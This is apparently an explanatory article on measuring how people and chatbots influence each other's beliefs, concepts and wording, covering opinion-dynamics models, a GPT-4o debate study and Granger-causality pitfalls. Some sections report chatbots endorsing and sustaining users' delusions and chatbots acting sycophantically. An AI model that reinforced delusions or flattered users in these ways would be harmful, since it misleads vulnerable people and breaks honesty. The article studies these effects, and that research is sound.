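Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, calls the ordinary ratio "realized weight" and measured it in 73,080 exchanges across eight small open models. Some updates landed outside the range between the model's own position and its peer's, including some where the model moved away from the peer, which gives a negative weight. The weight also varied with the wording of the peer's message, so researchers can't measure a model's weight once and reuse it.

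### When both sides move

Suppose the person goes from 30 to 40 while the chatbot goes from 80 to 50. The gap shrinks by 40 points, from 50 to 10. The person's move accounts for 10 of those 40 points, so her gap share is 25% and the chatbot's is 75%.

Each side's share of the closing can be calculated from the fraction of the starting gap it moved. She moved 0.2 of the gap and the chatbot moved 0.6, so together they closed 0.8 of it, and her share was 0.2/0.8, or 25%. But her share would also be 25% if she had moved one point and the chatbot three, so a study should report the size of the closing alongside the share.

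Because both sides move, her weight of advice also depends on which of the chatbot's positions counts as the advice. It is 0.2 measured against the chatbot's starting position, but 10/20, or 0.5, measured against its final position of 50. The starting position is the safer choice, because her own arguments may have helped move the chatbot to 50.

The share also has to be corrected for drift. If people in a control group go from 30 to 34 over the same period, only 6 of her 10 points are attributable to the conversation. The conversation therefore closed the gap by 6 + 30 = 36 points, and her share of that is 6/36, or about 17%.

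This calculation assumes that the chatbot would have stayed at 80 without her. If it would have dropped to 60 anyway, only 10 of the 30 points it moved are due to her, and her share rises to 6/16, or 37.5%. A study that corrects only one side's movement for drift will therefore tend to understate that side's share.

The simple formula also assumes that each side moves toward the other and stops before passing it. The table shows what happens otherwise.

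| Case | Person | AI | Fall in the gap | Person's movement divided by the fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They cross over | 30 → 70 | 80 → 40 | 20 | 200% |
| The person overshoots | 30 → 90 | 80 → 80 | 40 | 150% |
| The person moves away | 30 → 20 | 80 → 50 | 20 | −50% |
| Both move the same way | 30 → 40 | 80 → 90 | 0 | Undefined |

A reasonable fix for the first two cases is to divide by the two sides' total movement toward each other instead of by the fall in the gap. The pair who crossed over each moved 40 points, so each gets 50%, and the person who overshot gets 100%. No percentage makes sense for the last two cases, so it is better to report each side's movement with its sign. Shares also become unstable when the gap barely closes, for the same reason that the weight of advice does when the advice is close to the person's initial estimate. For a group, adding up all the movements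 before dividing is safer than averaging individual shares.

### What an agreed value reveals

Sometimes researchers know where both sides started and where they ended up agreeing, but not how they got there. Two standard models of opinion change show what researchers can infer in that case.

In the DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each party repeatedly replaces its position with a weighted average of its own position and its partner's. Let *h* be the person's position and *a* the AI's. If *p* is the weight she gives the AI and *q* the weight the AI gives her, then in each round

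next *h* = (1 − *p*) × *h* + *p* × *a*

next *a* = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *h*.

Each round multiplies the gap by 1 − *p* − *q*. With *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.6, the first round takes the pair from 30 and 80 to 40 and 50, as in the example above, and later rounds bring both to 42.5. In general, the two sides settle at

(*q* × starting *h* + *p* × starting *a*) / (*p* + *q*),

which means that the person's share of the whole closing is *p*/(*p* + *q*). If a pair starts at 30 and 80 and agrees on 50, her share is 20/50, so *p* and *q* are in the ratio 2 to 3. The AI gave her one and a half times the weight that she gave it.

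Researchers can work out only this ratio from the agreed value. Weights of 0.2 and 0.3 give an agreed value of 50, and so do weights of 0.02 and 0.03. To find the weights themselves, researchers also need the speed of convergence. The gap halves every round with the first pair of weights and shrinks by 5% with the second.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds a pull back to the starting position. The person's rule becomes

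next *h* = *s* × [(1 − *p*) × *h* + *p* × *a*] + (1 − *s*) × starting *h*,

where *s* is her susceptibility to influence. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) explains the two extremes: someone with a susceptibility of 1 is fully open to influence, and someone with a susceptibility of 0 never moves. The survey also describes the starting position as a private opinion that stays fixed while the opinion a person expresses changes.

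Suppose the chatbot stays at 80, and the person has *p* = 0.25 and *s* = 0.8. She moves from 30 to 40, then to 46, and settles at 55, so 25 points of the gap never close. Under the DeGroot model, she would have ended at 80. But the DeGroot model gives the same first step, from 30 to 40, for a fully open person with *p* = 0.2, so a single before-and-after measurement can't distinguish the two models.

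For people, the Friedkin-Johnsen model has some experimental support. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Bullo, who described it in 2017 as the only model of its type tested in a consistent series of experiments on people.

### Why the inference can fail for language models

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the DeGroot model predicts the value on which language models agree. The researchers had 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. In the prompts, they set each copy's starting view and told it how much weight to put on its own opinion, 80% for "self-confident" copies and 60% for "open-minded" ones.

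The copies converged, and their disagreement shrank at about the speed the theory predicts. But the DeGroot predictions of whether they would end up for, neutral or against were right 32% of the time, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing. Groups discussing Bitcoin tended to end up against it, and groups discussing veganism tended to end up in favour, even when most copies had started on the other side.

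A default stance, the position a model takes on a subject when nobody has assigned it one, would explain this. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, added a pull toward a common default to the classical models and compared their predictions for groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control. The addition cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Anchoring agents to their assigned starting views, as the Friedkin-Johnsen model does, hardly helped. In the fitted equations, the weight on the assigned starting view was never above 0.04, while the weight on the default was between 0.17 and 0.37. Probine and colleagues caution that the default term may also absorb effects of the prompts and of the method for scoring opinions.

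A chatbot's default can badly distort the division of a gap. Suppose a person starts at 30 and the chatbot starts at 80, because a prompt has told it to argue for that number, while its default is 40. In each round, the person moves 0.2 of the way toward the chatbot, and the chatbot moves 0.2 of the way toward the person and half of the way toward its default. After one round, the person has risen 10 points to 40. The chatbot has dropped 10 points because of her and 20 because of its default, so it is at 50. These numbers match the earlier example, and the person's gap share is again 25%, but here the two sides influence each other equally.

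More rounds make the inference worse. As long as the pull toward the default persists and the person has no anchor of her own, both sides eventually settle at 40, whatever weights they give each other. Someone who applied the DeGroot formula to that agreed value would conclude that the chatbot gave her four times the weight she gave it.

Classical opinion-dynamics models may do better on subjects where a language model has no view. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss what kind of person a fictional "Noah" is. They scored each message for positive or negative sentiment over 20 rounds and estimated the influence weights that best reproduced the scores. The DeGroot model fitted DeepSeek V3 almost perfectly and Mistral Large much less well. In the Friedkin-Johnsen version, average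 susceptibility ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large, so here too the language models held only weakly to their assigned starting opinions. The researchers measured fit on the same discussions they used to estimate the weights, which is an easier test than predicting new ones.

Researchers can separate a partner's influence on an agent from the pull of the agent's default opinion by varying the agent's distance from each independently. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) did this in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, using pairs of agents from six models. They tested 12 statements with every combination of five starting opinions, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. This let them estimate how strongly each distance predicted the agent's next change of opinion. They also accounted for a tendency to agree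 with any statement and an attachment to the first opinion voiced.

The default was the best single predictor of movement in all six models. The partner's influence usually came second, but it tended to be the stronger effect in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Those two models also moved the least, so their partners' greater relative influence partly reflects a weak default. All these studies paired models with other models, and two copies of the same model usually share a default. A person talking to a chatbot has no reason to share its default, but the chatbot's movement may still reflect that default rather than the person's influence.

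### A debate in which both sides could move

Jiang and colleagues describe their debate study as the first large multi-turn experiment on controversial topics to track both sides' stances at once. They recruited 266 adults in the United States and assigned each person one of 50 topics, such as whether high schools should require community service or whether apps may sell precise location data. Participants rated their agreement before and after the debate on a nine-point scale, which the researchers compressed to five points for the analysis.

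The study randomly assigned each participant to one of three arms. In the control arm, people read a fixed statement opposing their view and could search the web. In the standard arm, they debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes and sent at least five messages. The personalised arm was the same, except that GPT-4o also received the participant's demographic details, a short self-description, some general opinions, and their first rating and written argument.

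In the prompt, the researchers assigned GPT-4o the strongest stance opposite to the participant's and said it could change that stance if the participant made compelling points. After the debate, they asked the model for a final rating with the whole debate still in its context.

| | Control | Standard chatbot | Personalised chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People analysed | 83 | 84 | 82 |
| Average absolute change, people | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
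| Average absolute change, AI | 0 (fixed text) | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| Average gap, before and after | | 3.46 → 1.71 | 3.54 → 1.65 |
| Pairs that converged | | 71 | 70 |
| Driven by the AI | | 44 | 45 |
| Driven by the person | | 22 | 14 |
| Balanced | | 3 | 5 |
| Converged but swapped sides | | 2 | 6 |

The group sizes add up to 249, but the preprint gives the final sample as 259. The manuscript for CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, repeats both figures. The statistical models use the group sizes in the table, so 259 is probably a mistake.

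Jiang and colleagues concluded that people barely moved while the chatbot moved a lot. People in the standard arm changed by only 0.12 points more than controls, which was not statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues also concluded that personalisation increased movement on both sides, but the evidence for this is stronger for the chatbot than for people. People's average change was only 0.06 points larger in the personalised arm than in the standard arm. The person had moved more in all six personalised pairs that swapped sides and in one of the two standard pairs that did, but eight pairs are too few to support much.

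Participants also rated, on a nine-point scale, how similar the AI's position was to theirs at the start and at the end. Compared with the control arm, perceived similarity rose by 2.3 points more in the standard arm and 2.9 more in the personalised arm. Jiang and colleagues argue that people noticed much less convergence than had occurred. The 2.3 points are 29% of the scale, while the actual gap in the standard arm closed by 44% of its scale.

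Much of that difference comes from subtracting the control arm, where people read a text that couldn't change. Their own views did not move toward the text on average, yet they reported about one point more similarity at the end. Without the subtraction, perceived similarity in the standard arm rose by 42% of the scale, close to the true figure. People may therefore have judged the total convergence fairly well, with some also reporting convergence where there was none. But they didn't notice that the personalised chatbot was more pliable than the standard one. On average, they rated the chatbot's sycophancy at 4.6 out of 9 in the standard arm and 4.4 in the personalised arm.

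### Did people really stay put?

The conclusion that people barely moved depends on measuring absolute change, which ignores direction. If one person moves a point toward the AI and another moves a point away, their average absolute change is 1, but their average movement toward the AI is 0. In the control arm, people changed by 0.75 points on average, but their changes cancelled out almost exactly, and the gap between them and the opposing statement grew by about 0.02.

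The published averages allow a rough estimate of how far people in the other arms moved toward the AI. The chatbot always started at the end of the scale, so it could only move toward the participant's side. In the standard arm, the gap closed by 1.75 points and the chatbot moved 1.19. People must have moved at least the remaining 0.56 points, a gap share of at least 32%, and more if some pairs passed each other on the scale. The same calculation for the personalised arm gives at least 0.42 points out of 1.89, or 22%.

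Debating the chatbot seems to have moved people about half a point toward it, while reading the fixed statement did not move them on average. The spread of the published changes implies a standard error of roughly 0.2 for this difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The chatbot still moved about twice as far as the people did, but the absolute measure hid most of the people's movement because random changes in the control arm were nearly as large as the directed changes in the standard arm.

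The measurement of the chatbot's movement had no real control. The zero in the table's control column is for a text that could not respond, so it doesn't show what GPT-4o would have said after ten minutes with someone who made no arguments. And because the model started at the end of the scale, any random variation in its final rating could only count as movement toward the person.

Some of that movement may also have been a return to GPT-4o's default. A prompt had given the chatbot an extreme view each time, and few people or models strongly hold an extreme view on every topic. The findings about defaults make this a serious possibility, although the result for GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family, suggests that the participants' arguments could have mattered more. The invitation to change its stance could also have contributed. If half of the chatbot's 1.19 points of movement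 would have happened whoever it was talking to, people would account for about 48% of the remaining narrowing of the gap.

Jiang and colleagues prepared a version of the chatbot for each side of all 50 topics. To test whether the chatbot was mostly returning to its default view, researchers could ask GPT-4o for its view on each topic with no assigned stance and see which version was closer to it. If it was, the versions that argued against the default view should have moved much further than the versions that argued for it. If participants' arguments were responsible, both should have moved about equally far when the arguments were equally good.

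## How can influence be traced in a conversation where both sides keep responding?

The gap share compares where each side started with where it finished, so it doesn't show whether one side's movement depended on the other's. In a real conversation it can, because each message answers the one before. Suppose the chatbot in the tram example drops to 50 as soon as the person expresses doubt, and she then accepts 50 because it sounds like a reasonable compromise. Her gap share is still 40%, but she might have stayed at 30 if the chatbot had stayed at 80, and the chatbot might have stayed at 80 if she hadn't expressed doubt.

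A chatbot can also repeat a person's own ideas back to her. She mentions a rumour that the tram operator is short of drivers, the chatbot includes it in a summary, and she takes the summary as confirmation. When two sides push each other in the same direction, the gap between their beliefs may not close, so there is no narrowing to attribute to either side. Programmers who simulate such loops can trace the influence exactly, because they write the rules for both sides. Researchers who study real conversations have to look for clues in the order of the messages or run an experiment.

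### Predicting one side from the other

The standard way to analyse the order of events is Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger formalised in 1969. One side "Granger-causes" the other if its past improves predictions of the other's future, beyond what the other's own past already provides. Let *h* be the person's rating after an exchange and *a* the chatbot's. In the simplest version,

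next *h* = *c* + *d* × *h* + *b* × *a* + error.

If *b* is reliably different from zero, the chatbot's last rating helps predict her next one even after accounting for her own last rating. A second equation with the roles swapped tests whether her last rating helps predict the chatbot's next one. The DeGroot model is the special case in which *c* is 0, *b* is the weight she gives the chatbot, and *d* is 1 − *b*.

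Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, stresses that Granger causality, despite its name, detects predictive relations between measurements, which need not be causal. Breathing, for example, affects both heart rate and blood pressure, so an analysis that leaves it out can make one of them appear to drive the other. The newspaper article in the tram example could have the same effect. If the chatbot found it two messages before the person did, the chatbot's change would predict hers, although the article caused both.

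The equation can also be wrong. Elvira lists several assumptions behind the usual version, including that it includes the right number of past steps and that the measurements contain no noise. Noise is a serious problem with ratings. Suppose the person's belief is actually at 40 but she leaves her slider at 50. The chatbot picks up the doubt in her messages and lowers its own rating, and next time she reports 40. The chatbot's drop predicted hers only because it reflected a doubt that her first rating didn't show.

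Anticipation can reverse the apparent direction of influence. Maziarz (2015), in *A review of the Granger-causality fallacy*, gives the example of companies that buy early because they expect prices to rise. Their purchases predict inflation, even though expected inflation caused the purchases. Similarly, someone who knows that a chatbot will ask for evidence may soften her claim beforehand, which makes the softer claim look like the cause of the chatbot's request. Maziarz also warns that apparent influence in both directions is a reason to suspect a common cause, because simulated series that share a cause tend to produce that result.

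Real influence can also go undetected. Willem Buiter's *Granger Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness* constructs examples in which a policy effectively controlled its target but failed the Granger test, because the policymaker kept adjusting the policy in response to the target. Similarly, a chatbot that reassures a user exactly as much as she wavers might hold her belief at 70 for an hour. The test would miss this influence because there would be no change in her belief for the reassurance to help predict.

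Researchers have applied turn-by-turn measures to story writing and emotions as well as to beliefs. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that emotion followed a more similar course in users' messages and their chatbots' replies than in those of randomly paired users and chatbots. This shows that the two sides move together, but not which one follows. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) used equations like the one above to predict how positive each message would be. The coefficient was 0.35 in both directions. This could reflect changes of topic rather than equal influence, since a conversation that turns from a painful memory to weekend plans would make both sides' messages more positive.

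### A model of delusional conversations

The most detailed attempt to separate the directions of influence concerns people who came to hold delusional beliefs while using chatbots. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, considered it unethical to provoke such episodes in an experiment, so they analysed chat logs donated by 19 people, which contained 390,447 messages. Ten had mostly used GPT-4o and one GPT-5, while the model was unknown for the other eight.

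A language model labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, defined as apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It flagged 15.3% of the people's messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. Mehta and colleagues then estimated how earlier delusional messages changed the chance of later ones along four paths: from the person to the chatbot, from the chatbot to the person, and from each side to itself.

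Each path has a running total *z*, which starts at zero in every conversation. Before each turn of the speaker whose behaviour the path predicts, the model adds *u*, the number of delusional messages that have arrived along the path since that speaker's previous turn, and then shrinks the total:

new *z* = e^(−λ) × (old *z* + *u*).

A larger λ means that influence fades faster. The half-life, ln(2)/λ, is the number of the speaker's own turns it takes for influence to halve. To predict a message from the person, the model multiplies each total by a coefficient β and adds the results to her baseline α:

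log-odds of a delusional message = α + β(chatbot to person) × *z*(chatbot to person) + β(person to herself) × *z*(person to herself).

The equation for the chatbot has the same form. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds. The table's columns for the first three replies, derived from the published estimates, give the effect of a single delusional message on the speaker who receives it.

| Path | β | Half-life in turns | 1st reply | 2nd reply | 3rd reply | Average influence in the logs |
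| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to person | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| Person to herself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The coefficient of 5.68 overstates the person's influence on the chatbot, because influence shrinks once before the first reply, in this direction by 78%. With average baselines and no earlier delusional messages, one delusional message from the person raises the chance that the chatbot's next reply is delusional from about 7% to 21%. One from the chatbot raises the chance that the person's next message is delusional from about 5% to 8%.

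The chatbot's influence lasts longer, so it eventually overtakes the person's. The two are equal when

5.68 × e^(−1.51*t*) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86*t*),

which gives *t* = ln(5.68/1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86), or about 2.3 turns. From the third reply onward, then, the chatbot's message has the larger remaining effect. But by that point neither effect amounts to much. The person's message raises the odds of a delusional reply by about 6% and the chatbot's by about 10%.

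Adding up a message's effects on all later turns gives a better comparison. The sum is β/(e^λ − 1), or about 1.6 from person to chatbot and 0.9 from chatbot to person. Per message, the people influenced the chatbots more, even though their influence faded faster. But the average influence in the logs was higher from chatbot to person (0.38 against 0.24, with overlapping confidence intervals), apparently mainly because the chatbots sent more delusional messages (59,822 against 27,677).

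The chatbots' influence on themselves was the strongest overall. It overtook the person's influence on the chatbot after about 1.2 turns, so it was already larger at the second reply. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, it raised the odds of a delusion more than sevenfold. Mehta and colleagues conclude that people tended to set off sharp increases in delusional content, which the chatbots then sustained.

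### How far to trust the estimates

To test whether the chatbots influenced people, Mehta and colleagues compared their two-way model with a one-way model that left out the chatbot-to-person path. The two-way model fitted significantly better (χ² = 2,988.49 with 3 degrees of freedom, *p* < 0.001), but with roughly 181,000 messages from people, even a slight improvement is highly significant. The log-likelihood rose by about 1,494, so the two-way model gave each message's actual label a probability about 0.8% higher on average. The test is good evidence that the chatbots' messages help predict what people wrote next, but not that they had a large effect.

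Labelling errors could have created part of that information. When Mehta and colleagues compared the labels with the majority view of three human raters, about a third of the user messages flagged as delusional were false alarms, and the labelling model missed a fifth of the delusional ones. It did somewhat better on chatbot messages, where a quarter of the flags were false alarms and it missed 18% of the delusional messages. As with the misplaced slider, when the label misses a delusion that the person has already expressed, the chatbot's reply can act as a proxy for it and appear to cause her next message. The labelling model also read the three preceding messages as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made it more likely to flag whatever the person wrote next.

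I would worry more about the subject of the conversation.

The model gives each person a single baseline for all their conversations, even though someone might discuss a grand physical theory in one and dinner in the next. Delusional messages from both sides would cluster in the first conversation, and each would help predict the others even if none had influenced any other. An unmeasured common cause like this would probably inflate the estimates for all four paths of influence, especially the long-lasting ones, and the chatbot's influence on itself lasts longest.

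The sample is also highly selected. Many of the 19 people belonged to a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, so the logs overrepresent conversations that went badly. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) shows how much selection can matter. The researchers took excerpts containing harmful chatbot behaviour from similar logs and had newer and older models answer the same user messages. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, showed delusional behaviours in 50.3% of its new replies, compared with 86.2% in the originals. The researchers had expected a drop because they had chosen the excerpts for their harmful replies.

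### Changing the chatbot's side of the record

Researchers can't ethically lead people into delusions, but they can edit a recorded conversation and see how a model continues it. This directly tests whether a chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed the user messages from 2,973 recorded conversations about tasks such as coding and mathematics, but replaced every earlier AI reply with "Acknowledged". Final scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set of conversations, short replacements and replacements as long as the original replies raised scores by almost the same amount (0.069 and 0.068), so the improvement didn't come from shortening the conversation.

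Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. With about six attempts per conversation, some improvements would occur by chance, but when the researchers reran one model's conversations without edits, the edited versions still did better.

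Experiments also show that a chatbot's earlier replies can influence its later ones, which the delusion logs alone could not establish. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), deleting a model's earlier replies in conversations about videos raised the accuracy of its final answer in all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points, and inserting wrong replies biased later answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) uses the term "context pollution" for the spread of errors and habits of style from one reply to the next. However, these experiments involve tasks rather than beliefs, and the small average effect that Li and colleagues found gives little reason to think that self-influence dominates everywhere.

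The same method can isolate the person's influence on the chatbot. *DailySafe* (2026) changed one earlier user message while keeping the AI's replies and the final request the same. In one case, a garage had a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user's message gave the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. When the edit removed the danger, between 69.6% and 82.8% of the models' warnings turned into advice to go ahead. A relevant fact from the user can therefore still decide a later reply, so the half-life of 0.46 turns in the delusion study doesn't mean that chatbots forget what users tell them.

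Replaying a recorded conversation leaves out how the user would have reacted to different replies. A real person who received "Acknowledged" five times in a row would have written something different, or left. Li and colleagues say their estimates exclude such changes. Similarly, in *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues scored each new reply but never added it to the conversation, so every model answered the same history. This makes the models easy to compare, but the method can't show whether a better reply would have changed how the person responded.

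### Experiments with people

To learn how a chatbot changes a person's position, researchers often use a fixed-partner design, in which the AI's position stays constant and only the person's can move. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, for example, the AI was told to argue for a set position. Comparing people who talked to the AI with a control group isolates the chatbot's effect. The design can't measure the person's influence on the AI's position, because that position is fixed.

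Even if a chatbot's position is fixed, it can respond to a sceptical user with more evidence and to a friendly one with praise, so the user still influences what the chatbot says. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them, the server that ran the chatbot never received information about who had seen the disclosure. The chatbot therefore couldn't treat the groups differently from the start, though it could still react if forewarned people wrote more guarded messages.

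Researchers can randomise the AI's starting stance and still let both sides change their views during the conversation. Suppose every person begins at 30, and a coin toss decides whether each person's chatbot begins at 80 or 20. If the two groups finish at 50 and 35 on average, the 60-point difference in the chatbot's starting stance caused a 15-point difference in people's final ratings, or 0.25 points for each point of difference in starting stance. This effect covers everything that followed from the starting stance, including any concessions the chatbot made. It doesn't show which message mattered or how much the person influenced the chatbot. To measure the person's influence, researchers would have to randomise something on her side, such as whether she has seen the contractor's letter.

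Wu and colleagues randomised the AI's stance on contested opinions, but participants saw only one response per question, so the AI couldn't change its stance. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, the chatbot could change its stance, but it always started on the opposite side from the participant. Because the participant's starting stance determined the chatbot's, the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two.

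Researchers can also randomise how readily the chatbot follows the person. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) assigned people to no conversation, a conversation with an ordinary chatbot, or a conversation with one instructed to be more sycophantic, before they made a final decision. Comparing the two chatbot groups shows how people's decisions change when the chatbot follows them more readily. This is one of the few ways to test a feedback loop directly, but the sycophantic instructions may also change the chatbot's tone and how much information it gives.

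A replay design removes the chatbot's ability to adapt. Researchers record the AI's messages from a live conversation and show them, in the same order, to a new participant with a similar starting view. Nothing she writes can affect what she reads, so any difference between how far her view shifts and how far the original participant's did should show how much the chatbot's adaptation mattered. But the recorded messages may answer questions she never asked, so if her view shifts less, it may only be because she found the conversation confusing.

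Several experiments with people come close to a replay. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025) compared a chatbot that tailored its messages with one that followed a predetermined strategy through all five rounds. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) assigned people to a human or an AI partner, and to either a live discussion or paragraphs written in advance. Comparing the four groups can test whether live interaction matters more with an AI than with a person, but each group had only 50 participants, so the study could detect only fairly large differences.

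The two largest comparisons of conversations with single messages give different estimates of how much more persuasive conversations are, but the estimates don't necessarily conflict. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. In *Just the Facts*, a single message retained an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue on conspiracy beliefs, which makes the dialogue about 27% more persuasive. But the 95% interval around the 79% runs from 58% to 101%, so the dialogue's advantage could be anything from none to about 72%, a range that includes both estimates from the first paper. The AI in *Just the Facts* also wrote the single message in response to reasons the participant had already given, an advantage that a true replay would lack.

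## Can concepts and word use converge too, and who adapts?

A person and a chatbot can give the same credence to a claim and still understand it differently. Suppose both put the chance of a tram line opening on time at 50%, but the person takes "on time" to mean on the announced day and the chatbot takes it to mean in the announced year, so their expectations about the project differ. Researchers therefore also study convergence in word use and in concepts, meaning how each side groups things and which things it treats as alike.

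### Comparing two sets of concepts

Representational similarity analysis compares how two systems relate the same items to each other. Neuroscientists use it to compare brain regions with each other and with computer models. According to *Representational geometry*, its main advantage is that researchers don't have to work out which neuron corresponds to which unit of a model, because they only compare the pattern of similarities within each system. The patterns can also come from behaviour. MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, lists people's explicit judgments of dissimilarity as one source.

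Suppose a person and a chatbot rate how alike a tram, a bus and a train are, scoring each of the three pairs from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation. At first the person thinks of a tram as a kind of bus, because both run along streets, and the chatbot treats it as a kind of train, because both run on rails.

| Pair | Person, before | AI, before | Person, after | AI, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
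| Tram and bus | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Tram and train | 2 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Bus and train | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The correlation between the two sides' ratings rises from −0.5 to 0.5. It would have risen by the same amount if she had kept her ratings and the chatbot had changed its own to 5, 5 and 2. To find out who moved, a researcher has to correlate each side's later ratings with its own earlier ones. These correlations are 0.5 for the person and 1 for the chatbot, so only she changed. Her later ratings also correlate at 0.5 with the chatbot's earlier ones, up from −0.5, so she moved toward the chatbot's view and not just away from her own.

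A real study would need more items, since a correlation over three pairs is very unstable. Twenty items would give 190 pairs. The study would also need a control group, because careless or tired answers lower a person's correlation with her earlier self. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the ratings, so it would stay the same if she came to see every pair as one point more alike.

### Agreeing on names

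In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) studied how a person and a computer come to share names for things that each sees only in part. Each pair sorted ten images of notched circles into up to three groups, labelled A, B and C. The person saw the circles in grey and could see their size, lightness and notch angle. The computer received numbers for lightness and two dimensions of colour. Neither had enough information to sort the circles accurately alone.

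The two took turns proposing a name for a circle, and the other accepted or rejected it, 200 times in all. In one version of the game, the computer decided with a Metropolis-Hastings rule, borrowed from a standard method for drawing samples from complicated probability distributions. The listener accepts a proposed name with probability

min(1, P(category | proposed name) / P(category | current name)).

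The category is the group in which the listener has privately placed the circle, and both probabilities come from the listener's experience of which names go with which categories. Suppose the computer has put a circle in its second category and currently calls it A. If 60% of the things called B belong in that category and only 30% of the things called A do, the ratio is 2 and the computer always accepts B. If the figures are 20% and 80%, it accepts B a quarter of the time.

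Occasionally accepting a worse name keeps the pair from getting stuck on an early choice. If both sides follow the rule and propose names based on what they know, the names should in the long run match those that someone with both sets of observations would use, even though neither side has to reveal what it sees.

People were free to accept or reject names, and their decisions partly followed the rule. On average, their acceptance rate was about 0.20 + 0.65 × *r*, where *r* is the probability the rule gives. They accepted roughly 20% of the names the rule would always reject and 85% of those it would always accept, though individuals varied widely. But any listener who prefers names that fit would produce an upward slope, so the slope isn't evidence for this rule in particular. Okumura and colleagues also inferred each person's beliefs partly from the names that person had accepted, which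 could make the rule seem to match people's decisions better than it does.

The researchers recruited 90 people and analysed data from 69, after excluding those who were inactive or did not follow the instructions. The computer used the rule with some people, accepted every name from others, and rejected every name from the rest. In the table, the pooled pattern is what the researchers' model predicts for someone with both sides' observations. A match of 1 is perfect. For agreement with the true groups, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

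| | Computer uses the rule | Computer accepts everything | Computer rejects everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People analysed | 26 | 20 | 23 |
| Computer's names, match with pooled pattern | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Person's names, match with pooled pattern | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Computer's names, agreement with true groups at the end | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Person's categories, agreement with true groups, start → end | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.39 → 0.47 | 0.34 → 0.32 |

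The computer's names came much closer to the pooled pattern when it could accept the person's proposals. Using the rule was not significantly better than accepting every proposal, so the experiment gives little evidence that a computer gains by weighing a person's suggestions. The differences among people fell just short of significance. The computer's private categories were about equally accurate in all three conditions, which suggests two sides can settle on shared names while grouping things differently.

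### Who picks up whose words

In everyday chats, the AI seems to adapt its wording more than the person does. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in eight languages. For a word or type of word *t*, a speaker's convergence score is

P(reply contains *t* | partner's message contained *t*) − P(reply contains *t*).

If a chatbot uses the word "route" in 10% of all its replies but in 50% of its replies to messages containing "route", its score for that word is 0.4. The measure is directional because it is based on how each speaker responds to the other's last message.

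In English, the chatbots averaged 0.442 for common nouns and the users averaged 0.141. For function words, such as pronouns and articles, the chatbots averaged 0.068 and the users 0.035. The chatbots scored higher than the users in all eight languages. Users' scores were close to those of people talking to other people, who scored between 0.10 and 0.13 for nouns. People therefore seem to adapt to a chatbot about as much as to each other.

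The noun scores probably overstate imitation, whether deliberate or unconscious. Blevins chose nouns that have synonyms, so that using one would reflect a choice of words, but the English list includes "code", "character" and "market". A chatbot can hardly answer a question about code without using the word "code". Function words depend less on the topic, and the chatbots' lead on them is smaller, though still about two to one.

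Other studies also find that models readily adopt their partner's language. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), models wrote replies for existing human conversations, and most used fewer new words than the people who wrote the original replies. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025), Kandra, Demberg and Koller prompted pairs of models to start with different styles and found that the models' sentence structures became more alike as they talked.

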